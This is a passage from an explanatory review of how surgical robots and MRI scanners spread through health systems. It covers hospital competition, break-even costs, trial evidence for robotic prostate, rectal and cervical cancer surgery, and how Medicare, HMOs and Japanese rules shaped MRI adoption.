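Barbash, Friedman and colleagues (2014), in *Factors associated with adoption of robotic surgical technology in US hospitals*, found the same pattern between 2005 and 2009. Hospitals were more likely to buy a robot if a larger share of the other hospitals in their area already had one. Large hospitals and teaching hospitals were also more likely to buy one. Areas with one more robot per 100,000 men had a 30% higher rate of prostate removal, which fits the market expansion that Horn and colleagues found.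 But hospitals in areas with many prostate cancer patients also have more reason to buy a robot, so the robots may not have caused all of the difference.

Wright, Tergas and colleagues, in *Effect of regional hospital competition and hospital financial status on the use*, examined 221,637 patients who had one of five operations on the prostate, kidney, womb or ovaries at 1,370 US hospitals in 2010 and 2011. Patients having a prostate removed were 2.64 times as likely to have robotic surgery in highly competitive markets as in uncompetitive ones, and patients having a womb removed were 5.30 times as likely. But among hospitals that had performed robotic surgery, the link with competition disappeared.

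The two results can both be true if competition affects whether a hospital buys a robot but not how much it uses the robot afterwards. They seem to conflict because pressure from rivals might be expected to increase both. But any hospital that has paid for a robot has a reason to use it often, however far away its nearest rival is. Wright and colleagues also conclude that competition may influence the decision to buy.

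Competition may instead have mattered little and simply coincided with something else that drove adoption. Competitive markets are mostly in cities, which have more specialists and more surgeons who trained on robots. Neighbouring hospitals may also deal with the same Intuitive sales staff, or hear from each other's surgeons that the machine works well. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that researchers can measure. Researchers would have better evidence if one hospital got a robot for a reason unrelated to its area, such as an unexpected donation, and they could watch what its neighbours did next.

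A rival's purchase of a surgical robot probably made hospitals more likely to buy one. Separate groups of researchers found this effect in different data, and it fits the shift of patients in the Medicare records. It is unclear how much of the spread this effect explains.

### How many extra patients cover the cost

A hospital that buys a robot for *P* dollars and uses it for *T* years also pays *S* dollars a year for servicing. It earns a margin *m* on each extra patient, after all costs of treatment except the robot's instruments, and spends *k* on those instruments. Ignoring interest, the number of extra patients it needs each year is

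*n = (P/T + S) / (m − k)*

If a robot costs $2 million, spread over seven years, and $140,000 a year to service, the hospital pays about $286,000 + $140,000 = $426,000 a year. An assumed margin of $6,000 per operation, less $1,750 for instruments, leaves $4,250 for each extra patient, so the hospital needs about 100 extra patients a year to break even.

Intuitive's accounts suggest these costs are realistic. Its service revenue in the second quarter of 2026 works out to roughly $148,000 a year per installed system, including its smaller Ion device. Its 2025 revenue from instruments and accessories comes to about $1,900 per da Vinci operation, slightly too high because it also includes Ion. The margin is the weakest assumption. With a margin of $4,000, the hospital would need about 189 extra patients, and with $8,000 it would need about 68.

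Prostate cancer alone could rarely bring in 100 extra patients. Horn and colleagues found that the average hospital gained 7.6 prostate removals a year among Medicare patients. Even if the gain among all patients was three times as large, it would be only 23. At most hospitals that bought a robot for prostate surgery, the robot would therefore have sat idle for much of the week and not covered its cost.

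Hernia repair and gallbladder removal could fill that time because they are much more common. A hospital that did 500 of these operations a year would need only 20% more of them to gain 100 patients. Intuitive's usage-based leases make a robot even easier to justify financially. More than half of the da Vinci systems Intuitive placed in the second quarter of 2026 were leased, and about half of those leases were usage-based.

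OR Manager's *Trends in robotic surgery for common procedures* (2020) summarises a study of 169,404 patients at 73 Michigan hospitals. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of all general surgery done with robots rose from 1.8% to 15.1%, and the share of groin hernia repairs rose from 0.7% to 28.8%. General surgery is still driving growth. Intuitive reports that US general surgery operations using its da Vinci robot increased by 18% in 2025.

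Much of the growth in robotic surgery in Michigan replaced standard keyhole surgery. Before hospitals began to use robots, keyhole surgery's share had been rising by 1.3% a year. Over the next four years it fell from 53.2% to 51.3%. Many of the patients who had robotic surgery could already have had an operation through small cuts without a robot, unlike most prostate patients in 2000.

Only extra patients help the hospital break even on the robot. If a surgeon uses it on a hernia patient the hospital would have treated anyway, a payer such as Medicare pays no more, and the hospital buys the robot's instruments instead of cheaper ones. At up to $1,750 per patient, 200 such patients could cost the hospital up to $350,000 a year, unless they go home sooner or avoid open surgery.

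Raising the robot's use from 100 to 300 operations a year increases the hospital's total spending if all 200 added patients would have come anyway. A manager may still see the wider use as a saving, because the robot's fixed cost per operation falls from about $4,260 to about $1,420.

### Advertising the robot

Horn and colleagues note that hospitals have advertised their robots heavily. Hospitals do this because a campaign can pay for itself with few extra patients. If each one contributes $4,250, a $100,000 campaign breaks even with 24 patients.

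Wright and colleagues describe marketing to doctors, hospitals and patients as widespread, but its effect on the spread of surgical robots as unknown. The growth in patients over several years after a purchase could reflect a reputation built slowly through advertising, surgeons getting faster with experience, or family doctors gradually changing where they refer patients. To isolate the effect of advertising, researchers would need to compare hospitals that bought and advertised a robot with similar ones that bought one but did not advertise.

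Advertising can also inform people, for example by telling a man that his prostate could be removed through small cuts. But an advertisement that led him to expect a better chance of survival would mislead him, because nobody had shown that robotic surgery improved survival.

### England and South Korea

Robots also spread fast in the English National Health Service (NHS), where hospitals had less to gain from winning patients than in the United States. *The diffusion of robotic surgery* (Maynou, Pearson and colleagues, 2022) followed 173 hospitals from 2000 to 2018. St Mary's Hospital in London had the first da Vinci robot in 2000. The robot's share of prostate removals rose from 5% in 2006 to 88% in 2018. An English hospital needs approval from its board and from the local body that pays for care before it can buy a robot, but it otherwise has considerable freedom to do so.

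Hospitals with more urologists, the surgeons who operate on the prostate and bladder, were quicker to adopt. Those with a robot had an average of 3.5 urologists when they bought it, while those without one had 1.3. Maynou and colleagues suggest that a larger group of urologists has more bargaining power, which would fit Robinson and Luft's view that doctors push hospitals to buy equipment. But a hospital with more urologists also tends to have more prostate patients, and so a stronger case for a robot, and the analysis adjusted for total admissions but not for the number of prostate operations. Hospitals in wealthier areas were also more likely to adopt. Maynou and colleagues did not test whether hospitals responded to rivals' purchases, so competition may have played a part in England too.

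In 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments, recommended robots for prostate removal only in centres that would do at least 150 such operations a year, because of the robots' cost. A robot costs about £383,000 a year, including £140,000 for maintenance and the £1.7 million price spread over seven years. That is £2,550 per patient at 150 operations a year and £7,660 at 50, plus about £1,000 each for disposable instruments. The advice was not binding, and only 29 of the 53 hospitals that used robots for prostate removal ever reached 150 operations in a year.

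English hospitals were much slower than American ones to use the robot for other operations. *Trends in the diffusion of robotic surgery* (Marcus, Hughes‐Hallett and colleagues, 2017) counted NHS operations from 2006 to 2014. The table compares its figures with those of Wright and colleagues for the United States.

| Share of operations done with a robot | US, 2010–2011 | England, 2010–11 | England, 2014–15 |
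|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate removal | 67.6% | 25.4% | 62.7% |
| Partial kidney removal | 34.2% | 6.8% | 27.0% |
| Womb removal | 10.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

By 2014–15, England had nearly reached the earlier American level for prostate and partial kidney removal, but not for womb removal. The two datasets may define womb removal differently, though probably not by enough to explain a gap this large.

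Marcus and colleagues argue that cost alone cannot explain why the robot spread at such different rates within England. They suspect that surgeons saw less reason to use it for shorter and simpler operations, especially those surgeons already skilled at standard keyhole surgery. American surgeons had the same reasons to hesitate. A likely difference is that an American hospital could earn more by using its robot for many common operations, but neither study tested this. Marcus and colleagues also mention advertising to patients as a possible influence in countries where private payers are more important.

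South Korea's single public insurer does not cover robotic surgery, so patients pay for it themselves or through private insurance. A hospital can therefore earn money directly from a robotic operation, which it cannot do under Medicare's rules. *The institutional impact of robotic surgery adoption* (Ro and Do, 2025) compares each hospital's volume before and after it bought a robot, using the insurer's records from 2005 to 2017.

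Prostate cancer operations rose by about 4.9 a quarter immediately after a hospital bought a robot, then grew by about 1.1 more each quarter than they had before. A year after the purchase, the hospital would be doing about nine more of these operations a quarter than its earlier trend implied. Thyroid cancer operations, the other main use of robots in the country, did not change significantly, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial increase.

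Ro and Do also report that tests for PSA, a blood marker used to look for prostate cancer, increased relative to their earlier trend. Their coefficients imply that the number of tests, adjusted for the number of patients, had been falling by about 4.9 a quarter and afterwards fell by about 1.4. This would fit hospitals looking for more patients to operate on, although testing was still declining.

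Ro and Do mention several possible causes of the growth in surgery, including advertising, patients moving from nearby hospitals and doctors encouraging more treatment, but they did not test them and had no comparison group of hospitals without robots. A general rise in prostate cancer is a less plausible explanation for the sudden jump in prostate operations than for the slower growth that followed, but a hospital that expanded its cancer department in the same quarter would have the same jump.

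## Did patients do better after robotic surgery?

Surgical robots have helped some patients, but the benefit depends on the operation and on what surgeons would otherwise have done. Men who had their prostate removed with a robot lost less blood than men who had open surgery. In one large trial with experienced surgeons, rectal cancer came back less often after robotic surgery than after standard keyhole surgery. But women with early cervical cancer were more likely to die after an operation through small cuts, with or without a robot, than after open surgery.

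### What a trial can rule out

A trial that finds no difference between two operations may tell doctors very little. Suppose 10% of patients have complications after robotic surgery and 10% after open surgery. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, which is the range of true differences that fit the data, is roughly

*d ± 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)*

where *d* is the observed difference, *p₁* and *p₂* are the two complication rates and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of patients. With 100 patients in each group, the interval runs from 8.3 percentage points in the robot's favour to 8.3 points against it. The robot might prevent most complications or nearly double them, so the trial has shown no benefit but has not ruled one out. With 10,000 patients in each group, the interval shrinks to 0.8 points either way, and any benefit must be small. A trial shows harm when the whole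 interval lies on the side that favours the older operation.

### Prostate removal

*Robot-assisted Laparoscopic Prostatectomy versus Open Radical Retropubic Prostatectomy* (Yaxley, Coughlin and colleagues, 2016) reports the first randomised comparison of robotic and open prostate removal, which involved 326 men at a hospital in Brisbane, Australia. Twelve weeks after surgery, the men's urinary function scores were 82.5 with the robot and 83.8 with open surgery, on a scale where 100 is best. Their sexual function scores were 38.9 and 35.0, a difference that chance could explain.

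Coughlin, Yaxley and colleagues (2018), in *Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy*, followed the same men for two years. At the end, urinary scores were 91.3 after robotic surgery and 90.9 after open surgery. Equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a margin set in advance, found urinary and sexual function equivalent at 6, 12 and 24 months. This largely rules out a meaningful difference in function, at least for the surgeons who took part.

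*Perioperative, Oncological, and Functional Outcomes* (Nahas, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison in São Paulo, Brazil, where 327 men had surgery. The table's figures come from *Robotic versus open radical Prostatectomy* (Moretti and Reis, 2024), which compared the two trials.

| | Brisbane, open | Brisbane, robot | São Paulo, open | São Paulo, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood loss (ml) | 1,338 | 444 | 720 | 250 |
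| Complications | 9% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Cancer at the edge of the removed tissue | 10% | 15% | 30% | 36% |
| Continent at 6 months | 87% | 87% | 82% | 90% |
| Potent at 6 months | 22% | 22% | 7% | 31% |
| Potent at 12 months | 30% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Blood test suggesting recurrence | 9% (2 years) | 3% (2 years) | 16% (3 years) | 24% (3 years) |

The trials defined continence and potency differently, so the open and robotic figures are comparable within each trial but not between them.

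The robot clearly reduced bleeding. But only 1–2% of men needed a transfusion even after open surgery, so much of this gain may not have mattered to patients. Complications were also less common with the robot in both trials, although neither difference was statistically significant. *Minimally invasive radical prostatectomy versus open radical prostatectomy* pooled the two trials with an older trial of keyhole surgery without a robot, 1,051 men in all. The odds of a complication were about half as high after surgery through small cuts as after open surgery.

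The trials had conflicting results on cancer. In Brisbane, blood tests suggested that the disease had returned in four men after robotic surgery and 13 after open surgery. Coughlin and colleagues advise caution about this result because the two groups did not receive standardised care after surgery and some men had additional cancer treatment. In São Paulo, recurrence was more common after robotic surgery, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the pooled trials, the odds of leaving cancer at the edge of the removed tissue were 1.4 times as high after surgery through small cuts as after open surgery, but the interval ran from 0.99 to 1.99, so the result does not show harm or rule it out.

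Differences between surgeons may explain much of the disagreement. In Brisbane, one surgeon did the robotic operations and another did the open ones, so the trial compared two people as well as two techniques. More surgeons took part in São Paulo, and some may still have been learning to use the robot. Yaxley and colleagues advised patients to choose an experienced surgeon they trust rather than a particular technique.

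Robotic surgery looks better in larger studies that did not assign patients at random. *Comparative functional, perioperative and oncological outcomes of robot-assisted and open radical prostatectomy* (Suartz and colleagues, 2026) combined 27 studies, including the few randomised trials, with 38,530 patients in total. Robotic surgery was associated with fewer complications, hospital stays 1.4 days shorter, better erections and less cancer recurrence at two years. But patients who choose robotic surgery may be healthier to begin with, as were the extra men US hospitals gained in Horn and colleagues' study.

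The study with the longest follow-up has the same problem. *Functional and Oncological Outcomes After Open Versus Robot-assisted Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy* (Lantz, Bock and colleagues, 2021) followed men at 14 Swedish hospitals for eight years. Prostate cancer killed 40 of 2,699 men (1.5%) after robotic surgery and 25 of 885 (2.8%) after open surgery. Incontinence was about equally common, at 27% and 29%. Lantz and colleagues say they cannot attribute the difference in deaths to the surgical technique, because the men were not randomised. The result is still reassuring, since a large harm from the robot would probably have shown up.

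In all these comparisons with open surgery, the benefit could come from the small cuts rather than the robot. German researchers tested the robot itself by comparing it with standard keyhole surgery at four hospitals, without telling patients which operation they had received. The Hospitalist (2020) reported that after three months, 54.3% of men were continent after robotic surgery and 45.6% after standard keyhole surgery, or about one extra continent man for every 11 or 12 robotic operations. Stolzenburg, Holze and colleagues (2022) found in *Robotic-assisted Versus Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy* that this difference had faded by 12 months. But among men who were potent beforehand and whose surgeons had spared the nerves, potency was still better after robotic surgery. Cancer results at 12 months did not differ significantly.

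### Rectal cancer

Surgeons expected the robot to be particularly useful for rectal cancer. They have to remove the rectum and the fatty tissue around it in one piece, deep in a narrow pelvis and close to the nerves that control the bladder and sexual function. This is hard with the straight instruments of standard keyhole surgery, and surgeons sometimes have to switch to a large cut, which is known as conversion.

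The ROLARR trial compared robotic with standard keyhole surgery in 471 patients at 29 hospitals in ten countries. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the keyhole ones. The confidence interval for this difference runs from 9.6 percentage points in the robot's favour to 1.4 points against it, so the trial showed no benefit but did not rule out a large one. Robotic operations took about 38 minutes longer. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* puts their extra cost at about $1,100 per patient, excluding the cost of buying and maintaining the robot.

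ROLARR was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit from the robot. The researchers expected surgeons to convert 25% of keyhole operations to open surgery and designed the trial to detect a halving of that rate. The keyhole surgeons converted only about half as many as expected, which left less room for the robot to improve on them. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 1,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12.2% to 8.1%.

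Some of the surgeons were also still learning robotic surgery. Surgeons could join the trial after as few as ten robotic rectal operations, and the typical patient's surgeon had done 91 keyhole operations but only 50 robotic ones. Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018) explain in *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR* that a trial can be biased when surgeons have mastered the old technique but are still learning the new one.

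The REAL trial, published in 2025, avoided this problem by requiring surgeons to have already completed their learning curve. Researchers at 11 experienced Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 1,240 patients with cancer in the middle or lower rectum to robotic or keyhole surgery, and analysed 1,171. After three years, the cancer had returned in or near the pelvis in 1.6% of patients after robotic surgery and 4.0% after keyhole surgery. The rate of recurrence was 55% lower after robotic surgery (confidence interval 8% to 78%).

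More patients were also alive and free of cancer three years after robotic surgery, 87.2% compared with 83.4% after laparoscopic surgery. *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026), a summary by the European Society of Coloproctology, reports better urinary, sexual and bowel function at three and six months. The advantages in urinary function and men's sexual function lasted a year.

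REAL is the best evidence that a surgical robot can improve the outcome of cancer surgery, but the absolute gain is modest. Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão (2026), in *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, calculate that surgeons would need to operate on about 42 patients with the robot to prevent one local recurrence. Overall survival after three years was 94.7% with the robot and 93.0% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The difference in recurrence was only about 14 patients, fewer than the 69 randomised patients left out of the analysis.

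The results of the REAL trial may not apply to hospitals where surgeons have less practice. Silva-Vaz and colleagues support robotic surgery as the preferred keyhole method for cancer in the middle or lower rectum at experienced centres. Elsewhere, they consider standard keyhole surgery by an expert a sound choice. They also want researchers to repeat the trial in Western hospitals.

### Early cervical cancer

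The clearest evidence of harm comes from the LACC trial, which began in 2008. The standard treatment for early cervical cancer was to remove the womb and some of the tissue around it through an open cut. Many surgeons had switched to small cuts, which usually means less pain and a faster recovery. By 2018, surgeons in the United States used small cuts for about half of these operations, according to MDedge's *Cervical cancer laparotomy outperforms minimally invasive surgery* (2018).

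Researchers at 33 hospitals around the world assigned 319 women to surgery through small cuts and 312 to open surgery. After four and a half years, 86.0% of the small-cuts group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 96.5% of the open group, or about one extra recurrence or death for every ten women. After three years, 93.8% of the small-cuts group and 99.0% of the open group were alive, or about one extra death for every 19 women. The researchers stopped the trial early because of these results.

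A second study, of women treated in ordinary practice, also found shorter survival after surgery through small cuts. It was not randomised, but its agreement with the trial makes chance or a few unskilled surgeons a less likely explanation. MD Anderson's *Minimally invasive surgery associated with worse survival for women with cervical cancer* (2018) describes both studies, which researchers at the Texas cancer centre led.

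LACC provides less evidence about the robot itself. Only 15.6% of the women who had surgery through small cuts, roughly 50 women, had a robotic operation. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the results were similar with and without the robot, but 50 women are too few to show whether the robot made the outcome better or worse. The trial is evidence against operating through small cuts for this cancer, and that includes robotic surgery.

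The FDA cleared the da Vinci for hysterectomy based on 30 days of follow-up, which is too short to detect a cancer that returns years later. In February 2019, four months after a journal published the trial's results, the agency warned patients and doctors that surgical robots had not been shown to be safe and effective for mastectomy or for preventing or treating cancer.

### Womb and kidney removal

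Surgeons also used the robot to remove the womb for other reasons, often in place of keyhole surgery. *Are Costs of Robot-Assisted Surgery Warranted for Gynecological Procedures?* cites records from 358 US hospitals in 2007 and 2008, in which patients had similar results in most respects after robotic and standard keyhole operations. The robotic operations took longer and cost $9,640 per inpatient, compared with $6,973 for standard keyhole surgery. These records show no benefit from the robot, but differences between the two groups of patients may have hidden one.

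Robots may have helped kidney cancer patients by changing which operation they received. A surgeon can remove the whole kidney or only the part with the tumour. Removing only part saves more kidney function, but is difficult through small cuts because the surgeon has to cut out the tumour and stitch the kidney while its blood supply is clamped. The robot makes the stitching easier. The economist Amitabh Chandra and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2015 that robots had given more US patients access to the partial operation, which they associated with fewer deaths and less kidney failure.

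The evidence that robots led to more partial kidney removals is stronger than the evidence that patients lived longer as a result. Patients who have only part of a kidney removed tend to have smaller tumours and better general health, and researchers can only partly adjust for these differences. A European randomised trial of 541 patients, published in 2011, found that partial removal had no survival advantage over removing the whole kidney.

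### Surgeons' learning curves

A learning curve is the improvement in a surgeon's results over their first operations with a new technique. In a study of robotic prostate removal cited in the 2011 gynaecology paper, surgeons needed between 13 and 200 operations before their operating times levelled off. The average time fell from 424 minutes to 230, and the average learning curve cost $217,034. For rectal cancer, Silva-Vaz and colleagues cite estimates of 20 to 50 operations. The figures vary partly because researchers measure different things. Operating time is easy to record, but a surgeon may become fast before they are good at removing all the cancer.

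Spreading operations over many hospitals increases the number of patients whose surgeons are still learning. Suppose a region has 200 patients a year, and a surgeon needs 50 operations to become proficient. If two surgeons at one hospital treat all of them, the first 100 patients have surgery while the surgeons are learning, which takes six months. If ten hospitals each buy a robot and train one surgeon, the number rises to 500 patients over two and a half years. At the average figure for prostate surgery, training costs rise from about $430,000 to about $2.2 million.

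A medical arms race could hurt patients even if the robot works well, because surgeons spread over many hospitals take longer to learn to use it and may then do too few operations to stay in practice.

Some evidence suggests that robotic surgery is easier to master than standard keyhole surgery. Silva-Vaz and colleagues cite RESET, a European study of 1,078 high-risk patients with rectal cancer. In that study, robotic surgery had consistent results whether a hospital did many operations or few, but standard keyhole surgery did not. However, the hospitals chose which patients had which operation, and robotic surgeons at hospitals that did few operations may have trained at busier ones. If the finding holds up, spreading robots over many hospitals would do less harm than the example suggests.

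### Why the evidence came late

Major teaching hospitals were the best placed to study the robot, because they have researchers and many patients, and they were also the most likely to buy it early. Makarov, Li and colleagues (2016) found that 45.5% of major teaching hospitals in the United States acquired one in the early years, compared with 18.0% of minor teaching hospitals and 8.0% of non-teaching hospitals. Yet by 2008, researchers had published only 24 studies comparing robotic prostate removal with older methods. Ten of these had more than minimal statistical power, and six involved more than one institution.

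Doctors knew that good evidence was missing. Borden and Kozlowski wrote in *Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy* (2006) that randomised trials and long-term data were lacking and that nobody had established definite advantages over open surgery. Lowrance, Tarin and Shariat found in *Evidence-Based Comparison of Robotic and Open Radical Prostatectomy* (2010) that robotic surgery had spread rapidly despite a lack of high-quality evidence on cancer control, safety or cost-effectiveness. Open surgery had stopped being the main method in the United States eight years before the Brisbane results appeared in 2016.

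Neither the FDA nor payers had required a trial, and a hospital whose robot was attracting patients had little reason to pay for a study that might show no benefit.

Trials are also hard to time. If researchers start early, surgeons are still learning, and the results may make the robot look worse than it is, as may have happened in ROLARR. If they wait, patients and surgeons may already have a preference and refuse random assignment. Moretti and Reis note that randomising patients is hard where the technology is widely available. ROLARR recruited 131 patients at six British hospitals but only 59 at nine American ones, which would fit this explanation, although the American hospitals may have recruited fewer patients for other reasons.

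Trials also take a long time, especially when they measure survival. LACC took nine years to recruit patients, and surgeons kept doing the operation through small cuts in the meantime. The best time to randomise patients may be soon after a technology arrives, when a hospital has one robot and too many patients to treat them all with it. Random selection would then be a fair way to decide who gets robotic surgery. To keep surgeons' inexperience from making the robot look worse, researchers could train them before the trial starts, as REAL did.

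In England, NICE conditionally recommended 11 robotic systems in April 2025 for use in the NHS over three years while more evidence is gathered. Five are for soft-tissue surgery and six are for orthopaedic surgery. Robots were already used in 88% of prostate removals seven years earlier.

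## How did payment and regulation shape the spread of MRI scanners?

MRI scanners spread under different circumstances from surgical robots. They are clearly useful for diagnosing many conditions, because they show a brain tumour or a damaged spinal cord better than older methods do. Hospitals and clinics can also often bill for each scan, whereas Medicare paid nothing extra for a robotic operation. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many scanners a health system needs and which patients should be scanned, rather than whether it should have MRI at all.

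An MRI scan helps some patients much more than others. It can change the treatment of someone with a suspected tumour, but in someone with ordinary back pain it often picks up a worn disc that has nothing to do with the pain. Doctors still order many such scans. In *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) found that 9% of Medicare patients with low back pain had an MRI of the lower spine within a year of diagnosis. The fee is usually the same for back pain as for a suspected tumour, so the scanner's owner earns as much from either scan.

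### How Medicare paid for equipment

American hospitals were investing heavily before MRI existed, partly because of Medicare. Before the programme began in 1966, the share of older people with a Blue Cross plan, the main kind of comprehensive hospital insurance, ranged from 51% in New England to 12% in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. Medicare quickly brought coverage close to 100% everywhere, so coverage rose much more in some regions than in others. Finkelstein (2007), in *The Aggregate Effects of Health Insurance*, used this difference to estimate Medicare's effect on hospitals, with data on about 6,500 of them a year.

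She compared how the growth of hospital spending changed after 1965 in the regions that gained most coverage and in those that gained least. The estimate for a region going from no coverage to full coverage was 0.332 on a logarithmic scale. Medicare raised coverage by 75 percentage points nationally, so the effect on spending over five years was

*e^(0.332 × 0.75) − 1 = 28%*

Finkelstein's estimate rose to 37% when it covered spending across whole hospital markets, including newly opened hospitals. The earlier RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned people to insurance plans, implied an effect less than a sixth as large.

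Fixed costs may explain the gap. Suppose a machine costs $500,000 a year and earns $1,000 per patient. If 20 people in a town gain insurance, they bring in $20,000 and the hospital does not buy the machine. If 600 people gain insurance at once, they bring in $600,000, so the hospital buys it and can use it on everyone else too. An experiment that insures a few people in each town cannot detect this effect. Finkelstein found that new hospitals opened after Medicare began. She also found weaker evidence that hospitals adopted more heart technologies and spent more on patients outside Medicare. She and Robin McKnight found no effect on older people's death rates in Medicare's first ten years, although the program protected them from very large medical bills.

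Medicare at first reimbursed hospitals for a share of whatever they spent. In October 1983 it began to pay a fixed sum per admission, but only for operating costs, mainly staff and supplies. Many people expected the reform to make hospitals spend less on expensive technology. Medicare, however, kept refunding its share of capital costs, such as equipment depreciation, in full for another eight years, and did not stop completely until 2001.

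This made machines cheaper relative to staff. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 a year and saves $90,000 in nursing at a hospital where Medicare patients account for 38% of patient days, the average at the time. Ignoring other payers, Medicare refunded 38% of both costs under the old rules, so the machine cost the hospital $62,000 and saved it $55,800, a loss of $6,200. After 1983 Medicare still refunded 38% of the machine's cost, but it no longer reduced its payment when nursing costs fell. The hospital therefore kept the whole $90,000 saving and gained $28,000. It would now buy the machine, even though doing so raises the total cost of care by $10,000 a year.

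Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2008), in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*, tested whether hospitals responded in this way. They followed about 6,200 hospitals a year from 1980 to 1986 and compared hospitals with many Medicare patients, which the reform affected most, with hospitals that had few. The two groups had similar trends before 1983. Afterwards, depreciation grew by about 10% relative to operating costs at the average hospital. Hospitals with more Medicare patients cut their spending on labour and other operating costs, shortened patients' stays and adopted more new technologies. Their total capital spending hardly changed, so they probably spent less on buildings.

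MRI scanners began to reach American hospitals in the 1980s, at about the time Medicare started paying a fixed amount per admission. A hospital that bought a scanner could still pass part of its price on to Medicare.

### Where insurers bargained

Private insurers were more successful at slowing the spread of MRI. Under managed care, an insurer contracts with selected doctors and hospitals, bargains over their prices and limits the use of expensive services. HMOs were the strictest common form of managed care. Baker (2000), in *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care*, compared areas of the United States with different shares of people in HMOs. Hospitals in areas with larger shares adopted MRI more slowly between 1983 and 1993. In the mid to late 1990s, these areas also had substantially fewer scanners, counting those outside hospitals, and their doctors ordered markedly fewer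 scans.

HMOs could have this effect by paying less per scan, which makes a scanner less profitable, and by limiting use, which leaves it idle for longer. Bokhari adds that the limits may also affect patients with other insurance, because doctors tend to treat all their patients alike. Baker's other work, summarised by Garber in *Health Care*, supports this. Traditional Medicare spent less per patient in areas with many HMO members, although HMOs did not control those patients' care. Medicare sets its own prices, so the lower spending probably reflects fewer or simpler services.

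Lower prices may have mattered more than refusals of treatment. Garber also describes a study of 200,000 Massachusetts public employees and their relatives, in which HMOs cost less because their members were healthier and the HMOs paid less for the same treatments. HMO members had as many expensive treatments as other patients with the same illnesses. There is also reason for caution about the MRI result, because areas where many healthy people join HMOs may need fewer scans anyway.

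It is unclear whether patients lost anything. Garber notes that this depends on the value of the scans doctors did not order, which Baker did not measure. Research on two other technologies is reassuring. Areas with many HMO members had fewer places offering mammograms, the X-rays used to find breast cancer, and each did more of them. Patients sometimes waited longer for appointments, but Baker and Martin Brown found no evidence that doctors diagnosed cancers later or that more women died.

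Having fewer mid-level intensive care units may even have helped newborns, so putting a technology in every hospital may not always be best for patients. Baker and Phibbs (2002), in *Managed Care, Technology Adoption, and Health Care*, found that HMOs slowed the spread of these units, which are often in smaller hospitals, but had little effect on the most advanced ones. With fewer mid-level units nearby, more high-risk babies went to advanced units, where they had a better chance of survival. MRI scanners are different, because a scan at a small hospital may be as useful as one at a large hospital.

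### Buying before a rival

Competition affects whether and when a hospital buys. The price of a new technology tends to fall, so a hospital can save money by waiting. Suppose a scanner costs $2 million this year and will cost $1.8 million next year, and the hospital would borrow at 5%. Waiting a year saves $200,000 on the price and $100,000 in interest. Buying now makes financial sense only if the scanner would earn more than $300,000 this year.

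Business stealing can lead a hospital to buy a scanner sooner. A hospital with no rival waits if the scanner would earn $250,000. If it has a rival nearby, the scanner might earn another $150,000 from patients who would otherwise have gone to the rival. That brings the total to $400,000, so the hospital buys this year.

A hospital may buy even sooner to deter its rival, which economists call pre-emption. If a town has enough patients for only one profitable scanner, each hospital would like to wait until the price falls, but knows that the other could buy first and take the market. Either may therefore accept a loss for a year or two to be first.

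*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* separates the effects of business stealing and pre-emption on MRI adoption in US hospitals. It uses hospitals' purchase dates, the number of competitors and local demand to estimate what a scanner cost and earned, then simulates what hospitals would have done without each effect. Competition substantially changed purchase dates and hospitals' profits, but pre-emption explained only a small part of the change. Bokhari cites earlier work by William Vogt that found purchases consistent with pre-emption in towns with two hospitals, so pre-emption was probably a real but secondary motive.

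The difference between pre-emption and business stealing matters to a regulator. Pre-emption deters later buyers, so it can lead a hospital to buy a scanner too early without leaving the town with too many. Business stealing gives every additional hospital a reason to buy, even where existing scanners have spare capacity.

### Small scanners in Japan

Japan does not restrain these incentives. Hospitals and clinics there can buy a scanner without a permit, patients can go to any of them without a referral, and in 2008 most providers received a separate fee for each service. *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships* (Onishi, Wakamori and colleagues, 2016) found that under these rules more than 80% of Japan's large hospitals had a scanner. So did about one in ten clinics specialising in bones and joints, the brain or the nerves, even though a Japanese clinic has fewer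 than 20 beds.

Most of the 4,738 owners had a weaker scanner, with a magnet below 1.5 tesla, which usually takes poorer images and needs more time. The fees encouraged this choice. Insurers and patients together paid about ¥19,200 for a scan on one of these cheaper machines, 82% of the roughly ¥23,400 they paid for a scan on a stronger one. Scanners were also about 25% cheaper in Japan than in the United States, because six manufacturers competed for sales.

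Onishi and colleagues used these data to model the whole market, from manufacturers' sales to patients' choice of where to have a scan. They then simulated a cap like the one in France, at 7.5 scanners per million people, and two looser caps of 10 and 23. Society as a whole was better off under all three, so they conclude that Japan has too many scanners.

But patients were worse off under the caps because fewer places offered a scan. Manufacturers gained more than patients lost. The total excludes hospitals and clinics because the model assumes that competition leaves them with no profit. A tax on scanners did better than the caps, since it could leave everyone better off if the government shared out the revenue suitably. Even a cartel of manufacturers improved matters, because higher prices would discourage clinics from duplicating each other's machines.

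The model uses where patients go to estimate how much they value a nearby scanner, so it counts convenience but not whether a scan led to better treatment. It therefore understates the benefit of Japan's many scanners if the extra scans find disease earlier, and understates the waste if they mostly lead to unnecessary treatment.

### Doctors who own the scanner

Doctors who own a scanner can earn money from the scans they order. Since the 1990s, the US Stark laws have generally barred doctors from sending Medicare patients to a service in which they have a financial interest. But the laws make an exception for services in a doctor's own office, and many doctors other than radiologists bought scanners under this exception.

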